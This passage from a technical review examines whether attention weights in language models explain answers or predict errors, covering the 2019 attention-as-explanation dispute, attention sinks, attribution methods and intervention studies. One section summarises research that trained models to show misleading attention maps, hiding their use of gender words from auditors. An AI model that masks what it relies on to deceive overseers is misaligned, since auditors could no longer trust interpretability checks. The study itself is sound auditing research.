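Few studies of attention adjust for length explicitly. Nguyen and Salim (2026) did so in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is yes even if X is false. Models often answered no when X was false because they judged whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

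For the false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. The share was higher before wrong answers in all ten models. In Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, it was 7.1% before wrong answers and 5.4% before right ones. A longer claim receives more attention because it has more tokens, so they fitted a regression that included the claim's length.

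| Model | Difference in share | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

Length explained about a third of the difference in some models and almost none in others. The remaining difference was statistically significant in all ten models except Llama 3.2 3B. This is good evidence that the relation between attention and errors is not always a by-product of length. But the task is unusual, and a reliable difference between averages does not show how well the attention share would identify individual errors. The direction of the difference is also a reason for caution about training-free scores, because more attention to the user's text goes with wrong answers here, while Lookback Lens was based on the idea that more attention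 to the given text is a good sign.

### Using the score to decide when to search

Liu, Tang and Tung use BEATRICE in a system that decides when to look something up. The model first answers from memory. If BEATRICE's confidence score for the answer is at least 0.6, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system retrieves three passages from Wikipedia, has the model answer again, and scores the new answer. It repeats this up to four times, and if no answer reaches 0.6, it returns the one with the highest score.

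When asked which gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel, the model first answered "Moonstone", with a score of 0.57. After a search, it correctly answered "Diamond", with a score of 0.90.

Across the six datasets, the system's answers exactly matched the reference 40.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.0% when the model always searched once and 37.7% for the best competing system. The system generated an average of 3.6 answers per question, but the extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, since a competitor that generated as many reached 35.0%. On Gemma 4, the system again came first, with 31.9% against 30.4%. Liu, Tang and Tung did not run it with hidden states alone, so it is unclear whether attention contributed to these improvements.

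A fixed threshold such as 0.6 also requires calibrated scores. They fitted an isotonic regression on validation questions from the three training collections, then used the same curve and threshold on all six datasets. They report how well the scores rank answers on the new datasets, but not how closely the scores match the share of correct answers. The system still worked, although Ma and colleagues found that a curve fitted on one dataset can make calibration worse on another.

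Most of this research also does not report calibration on new data. The first version of Ostmeier and colleagues' paper reports a calibration error often below 0.10 for HeadEntropy, but only on the datasets used for training. Its comparison on new datasets covers only ranking. *Grounding Probes* reports only AUROC for its transfer tests and warns that users must set a new threshold if their data contain a different share of errors. A predictor that still ranks answers well on new data can therefore accept far too many wrong answers, or reject far too many right ones, until someone labels enough new examples to recalibrate it.

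## Whether attention weights explain a model's answer

Attention weights can help predict whether an answer is wrong. People also use them to explain the answer, for instance by highlighting the words with the highest weights. Researchers began to dispute this practice in 2019, mostly with experiments on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, reads a text word by word and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, after each word. The models in the main dispute ran one LSTM forwards over the text and another backwards. A single attention layer then combined the hidden states into one vector, from which a classifier computed the prediction.

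### Different weights with the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) said they would expect two things of attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction: words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should give a different prediction. They trained LSTM models on seven two-way classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

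To test the first property, they ranked each text's words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. The table gives Kendall's τ between the attention ranking and each of the other two. A τ of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means there is no association. Cells with two values give one for each predicted class. The last column is for a simpler model in which each hidden state depends on only one word.

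| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Word removal, LSTM | Gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

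Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM itself causes the weak agreement, because its hidden state at one word also contains information about the others. An attention weight on that position therefore applies to more than that word. The same is true of a transformer above its first layer. Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of only 0.29 between final-layer attention and the effect of blanking out a word.

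Jain and Wallace concede that long texts could also lower τ, because they contain many unimportant words whose rank is more or less arbitrary. But the same noise should affect the τ between gradients and word removal, which was generally higher than the τ between either of them and attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

For the second property, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many texts whose prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally held much of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In many cases, the difference they found was close to the largest possible. For example, one review called a film a waste of time, and the model gave "waste" a high weight. Moving the attention to "was" left the prediction at 0.01, which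 is strongly negative. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Changing the weights did change their predictions, probably because a few words decided them.

### Weights that a trained model could produce

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training, separately for each text, and kept the rest of the model fixed. A model computes its attention weights from its hidden states, so it might never produce those alternatives. The average IMDB review also has 179 words, so a search can adjust 179 weights to match a single output number, and its success is unsurprising.

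Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of LSTM. In the first, they made all the attention weights equal. F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. They dropped both tasks because attention can hardly explain predictions the model can make almost as well without it. One of these tasks, 20 Newsgroups, had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations.

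The second test measured how much attention weights vary when only a model's random starting values change. Eight models trained this way had similar weights on SST but very different weights for patients without diabetes, so finding alternative weights for those patients is less surprising.

For the third test, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. Its training minimized

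$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b),$$

where the first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second rewards a difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On all four remaining tasks, a model with clearly different weights kept its F1 within 0.01 of the original. For the same change in the predictions, however, its weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found.

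The fourth test gave various weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

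The original LSTM's weights clearly pick out informative words, but this does not establish that the LSTM relied on them. A list of symptoms from a medical textbook might also help the simple model, but it would not show how the LSTM works. The third test is also weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. The second model's weights therefore do not refute an explanation of the first.

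Part of the dispute was over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives people a sensible reason for the prediction, from a faithful one. A plausible explanation is not worthless just because others exist. However, they accept that their second models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

Whether attention weights explain a model's answer also seems to depend on the task. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), later experiments found attention weights essential to explaining models that compare two texts. That fits the test with equal weights, in which models often needed little attention to classify a single text. It also limits what can be inferred from the 2019 results about chatbots, which cannot answer a question without moving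 information between tokens.

### Removing the highest weights

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention identifies important words in the input. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the most important of the hidden states the attention layer combines. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classification changed. None of their models, which sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, was a transformer. Some used recurrent networks to combine information across words before the attention layer, some combined only neighbouring words, and some skipped this step.

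In the main recurrent models tested, the final attention layer weighs whole sentences. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the model's decision and removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in only 1% to 3%, so the ranking does contain information about which sentences matter. But in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. This is probably because the texts are redundant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them is enough for the model to reach the same decision.

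Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight required fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with a mixing step, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. High weights are thus a noisy sign of importance even at the attention layer, before anyone traces them back to words.

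### Training a model to hide what it uses

In all these experiments, the original models had learned their attention weights simply by getting better at the task. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to show misleading weights. They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to its training objective:

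$$\mathcal R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big).$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide. The penalty is zero if these words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed some of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender became a useful clue. An LSTM model gave 50.3% of its attention to gender words and was right 96.4% of the time. Training with a penalty on attention to those words reduced their share to 0.08% but left accuracy at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words was right 93.3% of the time, so the penalized model must still have been using them. People who saw the manipulated attention maps believed that such models did not take gender into account.

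In an LSTM, information about a pronoun can leak into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues blocked such leaks, the models tended to enlarge the vectors of the words being hidden, which compensates for their small attention weights. The method also worked on BERT, a transformer. One version penalized the highest weight in any head, in case an auditor checked each head separately.

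The method failed for the simplest model when the hidden words were an entire film review, which made up almost half of the text. The model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, about chance level, as its attention to the review fell to 8.7%.

The experiment means that an auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained cannot take a low attention weight as proof that the model ignored a word. It is not evidence that attention weights are misleading in ordinary models, whose training does not include the penalty.

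### Why a large weight can mean little in a transformer

The compensation through larger vectors can also arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose one head gives a first token a weight of 0.9 and a second token 0.1, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3). The head's result is

$$0.9\,(0.1,\,0) + 0.1\,(0,\,3) = (0.09,\,0.3).$$

The second token has a ninth of the first token's weight but contributes more than three times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore proposed measuring the size of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

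Size isn't influence either. If the later layers use only the first number in the result, the first token determines the outcome after all.

Several sets of weights can also give exactly the same result. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce 2. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens whenever the text is long enough relative to the length of the value vectors. In Llama-3.1 8B, each head's value vectors have 128 entries. For a text of 1,000 tokens, keeping the result and the sum of the weights unchanged imposes 129 conditions on 1,000 weights, which leaves at least 871 independent ways to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the head computes all 1,000 scores from a single query of 128 numbers and so could not produce most of these alternatives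 from the same keys.

Heads can also cancel each other. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and two heads. The first head gives input A a weight of 0.6 and input B a weight of 0.4. The second head attends to A and writes the opposite of what the first head writes from A, so the two contributions cancel. Only B affects the output, even though A receives at least as much attention as B in both heads.

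An input with a tiny attention weight can still matter, because its content helps determine how much attention it gets. For example, a head might respond strongly to a warning and hardly at all to anything else. In an ordinary text, the token in that place would have almost no weight, yet replacing it with a warning could change the answer. In one construction by Xu and colleagues, an input has a weight of about two billionths, and changing it still flips the output. They proved these results in the proof-checking language Lean. Real models seem to be less extreme. In Qwen3-8B, every input that the output depended on received an attention weight of at least 0.01 from at least 11 heads.

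Some attention layers contribute little to a model's performance. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 32 or 36 layers, starting with those that changed their input least. Most of these were late layers. Removing up to eight usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3 8B's accuracy rose from 0.821 to 0.823. Individual answers may still have changed, but a large weight in one of those layers is unlikely to have been essential to the model's performance.

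### Attention sinks in a radiology model

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Transformers often put much of it on a few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what those tokens mean. The first token is a common sink. Sinks make attention look concentrated, so a confidence score that rises with the concentration of attention will be too high.

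*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidence score for a model that answers questions about X-rays, and an attempt to correct the score for tokens with high average attention. The score is one minus a weighted sum of the last token's attention entropy, the disagreement between heads, and the variation in the size of that token's hidden state across layers. The correction removes tokens whose average attention exceeds a threshold, rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one, and calculates the score again.

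With weights of 0.8 on a sink and 0.1 on each of two other tokens, the entropy is 58% of its maximum. Without the sink, the other two weights become 0.5 each and the entropy reaches its maximum, so confidence falls. The correction can also raise confidence. Weights of 0.5 on the sink and 0.49 and 0.01 on the other tokens become 0.98 and 0.02, which are more concentrated. Mall and colleagues report only reductions in confidence, and would list such a case as having no inflation.

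In Mall and colleagues' main example, the model described a 3.5 cm mass in a lung. Correcting for attention sinks lowered its confidence from 0.81 to 0.79. When asked whether it was sure about the size, the model said yes, with a confidence of 0.82 before correction and 0.80 after. Mall and colleagues conclude that its certainty is genuine, but the small changes show only that sinks had little effect on the score. The researchers have not yet measured whether the score tracks correctness. The model was also highly confident when it mistook an apple in an artificial chest X-ray for a breast implant.

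Mall and colleagues also compared the region the model attended to with the region that radiologists or other annotators had marked.

| Images | Correct answers | Attended region matches the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| FracAtlas (bone fractures) | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| MS-CXR (chest X-rays) | 61.2% | 90.2% |

On the chest X-rays, 38.8% of answers were wrong, but the model attended to the wrong region in only 9.8% of cases. It therefore attended to the right region for at least 74% of its wrong answers. In at least 11.5% of the fracture cases, it answered correctly while attending to the wrong region. Mall and colleagues take the chest results as a sign that the model uses the image. They may be right, but they did not alter the attended region to see whether the answer depended on it.

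### Learning which attention matters

If some heads matter and others don't, one solution is to learn the difference. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) did this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, scores a part of the prompt by adding up the attention it receives from every head, with a learned weight for each:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_h \theta_h\, m_h(S),$$

where $m_h(S)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to part $S$ while the model writes its answer. AT2 chooses the weights $\theta_h$ so that the scores predict what happens to the output when someone removes parts of the prompt. Attention thus has to match the results of an experiment, a requirement that nobody imposed on the weights in the 2019 dispute.

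For programs that insert material such as a user's query or a retrieved document into a prompt, Sightline estimates which of these inputs the model used to produce its output. For each input, it records every head's average attention, its highest attention, and the input's share of the head's attention to the prompt, excluding the first token. Logistic regression then learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate use. It can treat a head's attention to an input as evidence that the input was not used, which is necessary if heads can cancel each other out.

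Xu and colleagues tested it on prompts from 2,103 groups of related software projects that they had not used in training. Three AI models labelled each input as used or unused by judging whether the output visibly reflected it. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for used and unused inputs, in percent. Labelling every input as used would score about 47.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B |
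|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Replace the input and measure the change | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 |
| Remove the input and measure the change | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| AT2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 75.9 |
| Predictor using hidden states | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 |

AT2 scores lower partly because it has a different training goal. When trained on Sightline's labels, it reached 75.8 to 81.0 across the four models in the study. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered Sightline's score by 6.6 to 13.7 points, so the differences between heads matter. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors did not help on Qwen3-8B.

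Attention has an advantage over removal when the prompt repeats information. Removing one copy changes nothing, because the model can use another. With two extra copies in the prompt, removal had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.69, compared with at least 0.99 for Sightline. Sightline also correctly flagged all 476 inputs whose distinctive names or numbers appeared word for word in the output.

Users can set Sightline's threshold so that it misses only about 1% of the used inputs on average, as long as new prompts resemble those used to set it. Xu and colleagues call this calibration, but it limits missed inputs rather than matching confidence to accuracy. At that threshold, Sightline still ruled out 44% to 66% of the unused inputs.

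These results are the best recent evidence that attention can show what went into an answer, but they are weaker evidence of how a particular model produced it. The labels describe a visible relation between input and output, which another model can also detect. Xu and colleagues had a second model process the original model's prompts and outputs. The second model's attention identified the used inputs about as well as the original model's did, with an average difference of 0.4 points. Sightline may therefore work partly by comparing the input and output texts.

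There is some evidence that Sightline detects used inputs that removal misses. For 84 used inputs, substituting one value left the output unchanged, but substituting another changed it. Sightline flagged 80% of these inputs, while removal flagged 46%. Even so, we can know that an answer drew on a document without knowing how the model got from the document to the answer, or whether the document was right.

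### From predicting errors to explaining answers

A correctness predictor's high AUROC is not evidence that low attention to a passage caused an error. Suppose the predictor flags an answer because one head attended little to the supplied passage. To conclude that the model was wrong because it neglected the passage, we would need separate evidence that the head's attention affected the answer and that more attention to the passage would have made the error less likely.

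Attention weights may help predict errors even if they don't explain the model's reasoning. Van Dijk and Ostmeier and colleagues predicted many errors from attention within the prompt, which cannot describe steps the model had not yet taken. RAUQ also worked almost as well with integrated gradients in place of attention weights, so its success does not depend on attention correctly describing the model's reasoning.

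A model can also be wrong when its map points to the right place. In the chest X-ray test, most wrong answers had such a map, so a well-placed map was of little use for catching errors.

Good confidence scores do not reliably identify faithful explanations. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options supplied by the user. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but its correlation with the faithfulness of the explanation for each decision never exceeded 0.38 in absolute value. They did not study attention, but their result concerns confidence and explanations in general.

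Tropeano and colleagues similarly found that a model can keep its accuracy after losing attention layers while the quality of its explanations changes a great deal. They explained each prediction with LIME or SHAP, then deleted the words that the explanation ranked highest and measured the average drop in the model's probability for its answer. A large drop suggests a faithful explanation. Removing a single attention layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy on BoolQ at 0.820, but the drop for LIME fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, the drop was back up to 0.342. Calibration generally got worse for Mistral and Llama models and sometimes improved for Qwen models. This measure of faithfulness depends on the model's own probabilities, so a less confident model can score lower for that reason alone.

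To support the claim that a model answers wrongly because an attention head neglects a passage, researchers would have to increase that head's attention to the passage and see wrong answers become right. They would also need to make equally large changes in other heads for comparison, since almost any disturbance can change some answers.

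## Experiments that intervene on attention and confidence

An experiment can show whether an attention connection affects an answer, which a correlation cannot. Researchers run the model twice on the same text, change the connection in the second run, and compare the outputs. Any difference must come from the change, though the change may not have affected the output in the way the researchers intended.

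### How blocking works and how it can mislead

To stop a token from drawing on another, researchers set the attention score between them to minus infinity, as the mask does for later tokens. The weight becomes zero, and the softmax divides the freed weight among the remaining tokens. *WISH* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, shows that every remaining weight grows by the same factor:

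$$\alpha'_{ik} = \frac{\alpha_{ik}}{1 - \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_{ij}},$$

where $B$ is the set of blocked tokens. If a token has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first turns the others into 0.75 and 0.25. The edit removes one token's contribution and also multiplies the others by 2.5. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this rescaling, but the weights then no longer sum to one.

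Because blocking alters the computation in this way, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) calls for controls that block other connections in the same layers. If blocking an arbitrary connection changes 10% of answers, a connection that changes 12% when blocked is probably not special.

If blocking attention between two tokens changes nothing, the result is also hard to interpret, because the information may have moved in an earlier layer or through a third token.

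An edit can also push the model into states that it never normally enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of common methods do this. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the edit can also activate parts of the network that normally play no role and still produce the output the researchers expected. Suppose an internal feature is always close to zero in ordinary text, but a large value would happen to lower the model's stated confidence. Researchers who raise the feature and see confidence fall might wrongly conclude that the model uses it to represent doubt. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Agreement between several kinds of edit makes a mistake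 less likely but does not rule it out.

### From the answer to the stated confidence

Users can ask a model how confident it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the reply comes from. The study used Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Most questions came from TriviaQA, and Gemma also answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions.

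The model first answered each question. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The main version of this prompt offered ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Other versions asked for a number from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 9. Gemma's ten-class ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

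Kumaran and colleagues focused on two positions, the line break just after the answer and the final colon, and used the token after the line break as a control. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the mask prevents its hidden state from depending on the request. If that hidden state already encodes confidence, the model computed the confidence estimate without being asked for it. However, the prompt begins by introducing a question and the model's own earlier answer, which may itself encourage the model to assess that answer.

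The first experiment added the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence hidden states to the hidden state at the line break. This raised Gemma's confidence rating, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Another experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, which reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's original hidden state in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token's recovered none. Copying the line break's hidden state from one question to another also moved the second question's rating towards that of the first.

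To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between pairs of positions, in all heads, across a window of 12 consecutive layers. They moved this window through the model and repeated the test on 500 questions. In the prompt, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 9 and left few tokens between the line break and the colon.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed at the peak | Layers with the largest effect |
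|---|---|---|
| Colon drawing on the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Colon drawing on the question and answer | about 10% | no effect beyond the control |
| Colon drawing on the control token | about 10% | – |
| Line break drawing on the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

These results indicate that information about confidence passes from the answer's tokens to the line break, and from there to the colon several layers later. The effects are modest, since blocking the main connection changed the rating about 11 percentage points more often than the control did.

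### The prompt for which blocking had no effect

With the ten-class prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues explain that this prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the two positions, so the information can reach the colon through them. When they blocked every later token from attending to the line break, 20% of ratings changed. Blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and blocking all of them except the line break changed 40%.

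The line break therefore passes on much of the information, but probably not all of it. When the model could access the answer only through the line break, it still changed 40% of its ratings. Kumaran and colleagues accept that other pathways may contribute, and warn against drawing strong conclusions from blocks that have no effect.

That warning also applies to their claim that the model does not work out its confidence when asked. They base this claim on finding that blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. But in the ten-class prompt, the model could have assessed the answer at the tokens between the answer and the colon, after the request appeared, and passed the result to the colon. The short prompt leaves much less room for this, so it is better evidence.

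In Magistral, replacing the line break's hidden state with an average had no more effect than the control, but restoring the state and copying it between questions both had more. The end of the written reasoning also contained information about the rating, which the model may have used when the line break's state was replaced.

Most of the hidden states that Kumaran and colleagues edited stayed within the normal range of directions and lengths, and they concluded that their edits did not produce unnatural states. However, adding the stronger version of the difference at the line break produced states whose cosine similarity with the originals was 0.992 to 0.994, whereas 90% of natural pairs fell between 0.998 and 1.000. The published figures do not cover attention blocking.

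### Why this does not validate an attention feature

The study gives good evidence that a stated rating reflects more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Despite this additional information, the ratings were slightly worse at finding errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

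The blocking results show that attention carries information about confidence, but they don't show that the size of an attention weight predicts it. For example, the colon could attend to the line break with a weight of 0.3 for every answer, while the value vector carried all the differences in confidence. Blocking the connection would then change many ratings, but the weight would have an AUROC of 0.5.

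The connections in this experiment also lie after the answer, in a prompt for a rating, and Kumaran and colleagues blocked all heads together. RAUQ, lookback ratios and HeadEntropy instead use weights from the answer's own tokens. Validating one of these methods would require testing the particular heads and connections it uses.

### Whether confidence and recall share parts of the model

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the parts of a model that recall a fact also determine its confidence. It uses eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets of mostly factual questions. To measure confidence, it trains a predictor on the final layer's hidden state at the end of the question to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that are correct.

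They then replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time with zeros. When removing a step changed the predictor's output, it also tended to reduce the model's accuracy. Changes in the predictor's output explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy, and the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. In a finer test on 100 questions, they blanked out the subject of each question and restored hidden states at one position and layer at a time. When this brought back the right answer, it usually brought back the predictor's confidence to a similar degree.

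Teplica and colleagues conclude that recall and confidence largely use the same parts of the model. However, they note that removing an early or late feed-forward step can leave a model unable to write coherent text. Accuracy and confidence can then change together for reasons unrelated to recalling facts. Parallel routes can also hide the importance of a single position.

The finer test also excluded questions for which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less. This left out many confident errors, which limits what the test can show about detecting errors. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the predictor may follow the model's preferred answer in such cases, even when it is wrong.

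Kumaran and colleagues seem to disagree with this conclusion. They edited the hidden state from which Gemma computes the first token of its answer, found no effect on the later rating, and inferred that the rating involves a separate evaluation. But they studied confidence in an answer already in the prompt, whereas Teplica and colleagues measured confidence before the model had answered. Teplica and colleagues also compared whole layers, each containing many heads. They observed that attention often moved information about the answer to the last position in different layers from information about confidence, so the overlap may be smaller for individual heads.

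### Switching off heads to find fragile answers

An intervention can itself provide a confidence score. Kim and colleagues assume that a well-supported prediction should survive the loss of a few heads, because others carry the same information. Their method, ASMI (Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information), runs a finished answer through the model with heads switched off at random in one layer, about 60% of the way up. It does this 40 times, and each head has a 15% chance of being off. For every token, it then measures how much the $S$ resulting predictions $p^{(s)}$ disagree:

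$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p^{(s)}\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Suppose one altered run gives "garden" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The average is even, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53. If both runs give each word 0.5, the score is zero, because the model is uncertain but losing heads makes no difference. The main version of the method also reduces the score when the competing words are similar, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

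ASMI was most useful for confident errors. Kim and colleagues took the most probable half of Qwen3-4B's answers and discarded the more fragile half of those. For comparison, they discarded the same number by token entropy. The table gives the share of remaining answers that were wrong.

| Questions | Before discarding | After using ASMI | After using entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (locations in very short stories) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
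| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (answered from memory) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

On BabiQA, there were 14 errors instead of 23 among 250 answers. For some of the confident errors, most altered runs repeated the wrong location, but a few gave the right one.

The gain is confined to confident answers. When Kim and colleagues added ASMI to a predictor that already used probability and entropy, the overall risk-coverage curve did not improve. They compared ASMI with 17 other scores in 12 combinations of model and passage-based dataset. In eight combinations, the best version of ASMI had a higher prediction rejection ratio (PRR) than the best other score, and the difference was significant in three of these. In the remaining four, its PRR was significantly lower.

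Kim and colleagues expected ASMI to do worse on answers the model gave from memory, because feed-forward networks store much of a model's factual knowledge. They tested this on SQuAD by removing the passages from the prompts. ASMI's PRR was 0.034 below that of the answer's probability with the passages, which was within the margin of error, and 0.054 below without them, which was statistically significant. But the two gaps are so close that they are weak evidence that removing the passages had any effect.

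A fragile prediction is not necessarily wrong. Switching off the four most important heads changed the prediction for 57% of the most fragile tokens on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, compared with 19% to 41% on the passage-based datasets. The TriviaQA answers therefore depended most on particular heads, yet ASMI was no better than ordinary confidence scores at detecting errors in them.

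ASMI does not validate attention weights as a confidence signal either, because it switches off the heads' outputs without changing the attention weights in that layer. Kim and colleagues write that their hypothesis would fail if equally large disturbances to other components of the same layer worked as well, but they do not report that comparison.

### Features with a known causal role

Researchers can also use interventions to choose the inputs of a correctness predictor. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features that affect an answer predict errors on unfamiliar data better than features that only correlate with correctness.

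One of the five tasks Huang and colleagues used has sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model has to determine whether the answer is the first or the second name. To find the part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hidden state that carries this information, they swapped parts of the hidden state between two sentences and looked for one whose swap changed the output as the task's logic predicts.

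To score the model's answer on a new sentence, researchers copied this part of the model's hidden state from that sentence into several others that the model was known to complete correctly. If the outputs switched to the names in the expected position, the model had probably computed the position correctly, and the researchers gave its answer a high confidence score.

On the name task with ordinary data, this method's AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.935 for token probabilities and 0.822 for a predictor using the hidden state of the last prompt token. With names from another language, the figures were 0.997, 0.767 and 0.607. The method did best in eight of the ten tests on changed data, two for each of the five tasks.

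The comparison changes both the features and how they are used. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of simple predictor to both sets of features. Over the ten tests, the average AUROC was 0.78 with the causal features and 0.71 with the last prompt token. The improvement came from three of the five tasks. In the other two, both predictors performed almost identically, probably because the causal feature was at or near the last prompt token.

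Huang and colleagues needed to know in advance roughly how the model solves each task. For a mixed collection of exam questions, they could use only the shared multiple-choice format. Because they used hidden states, their results do not show that attention weights would transfer equally well. The results do suggest an experiment that selects one set of attention heads by their effect on the answer and another by their correlation with correct labels, then tests both sets on new data.

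### From the reasoning trace to the answer

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before their final answer. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the trace the answer tokens attend to, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K math word problems.

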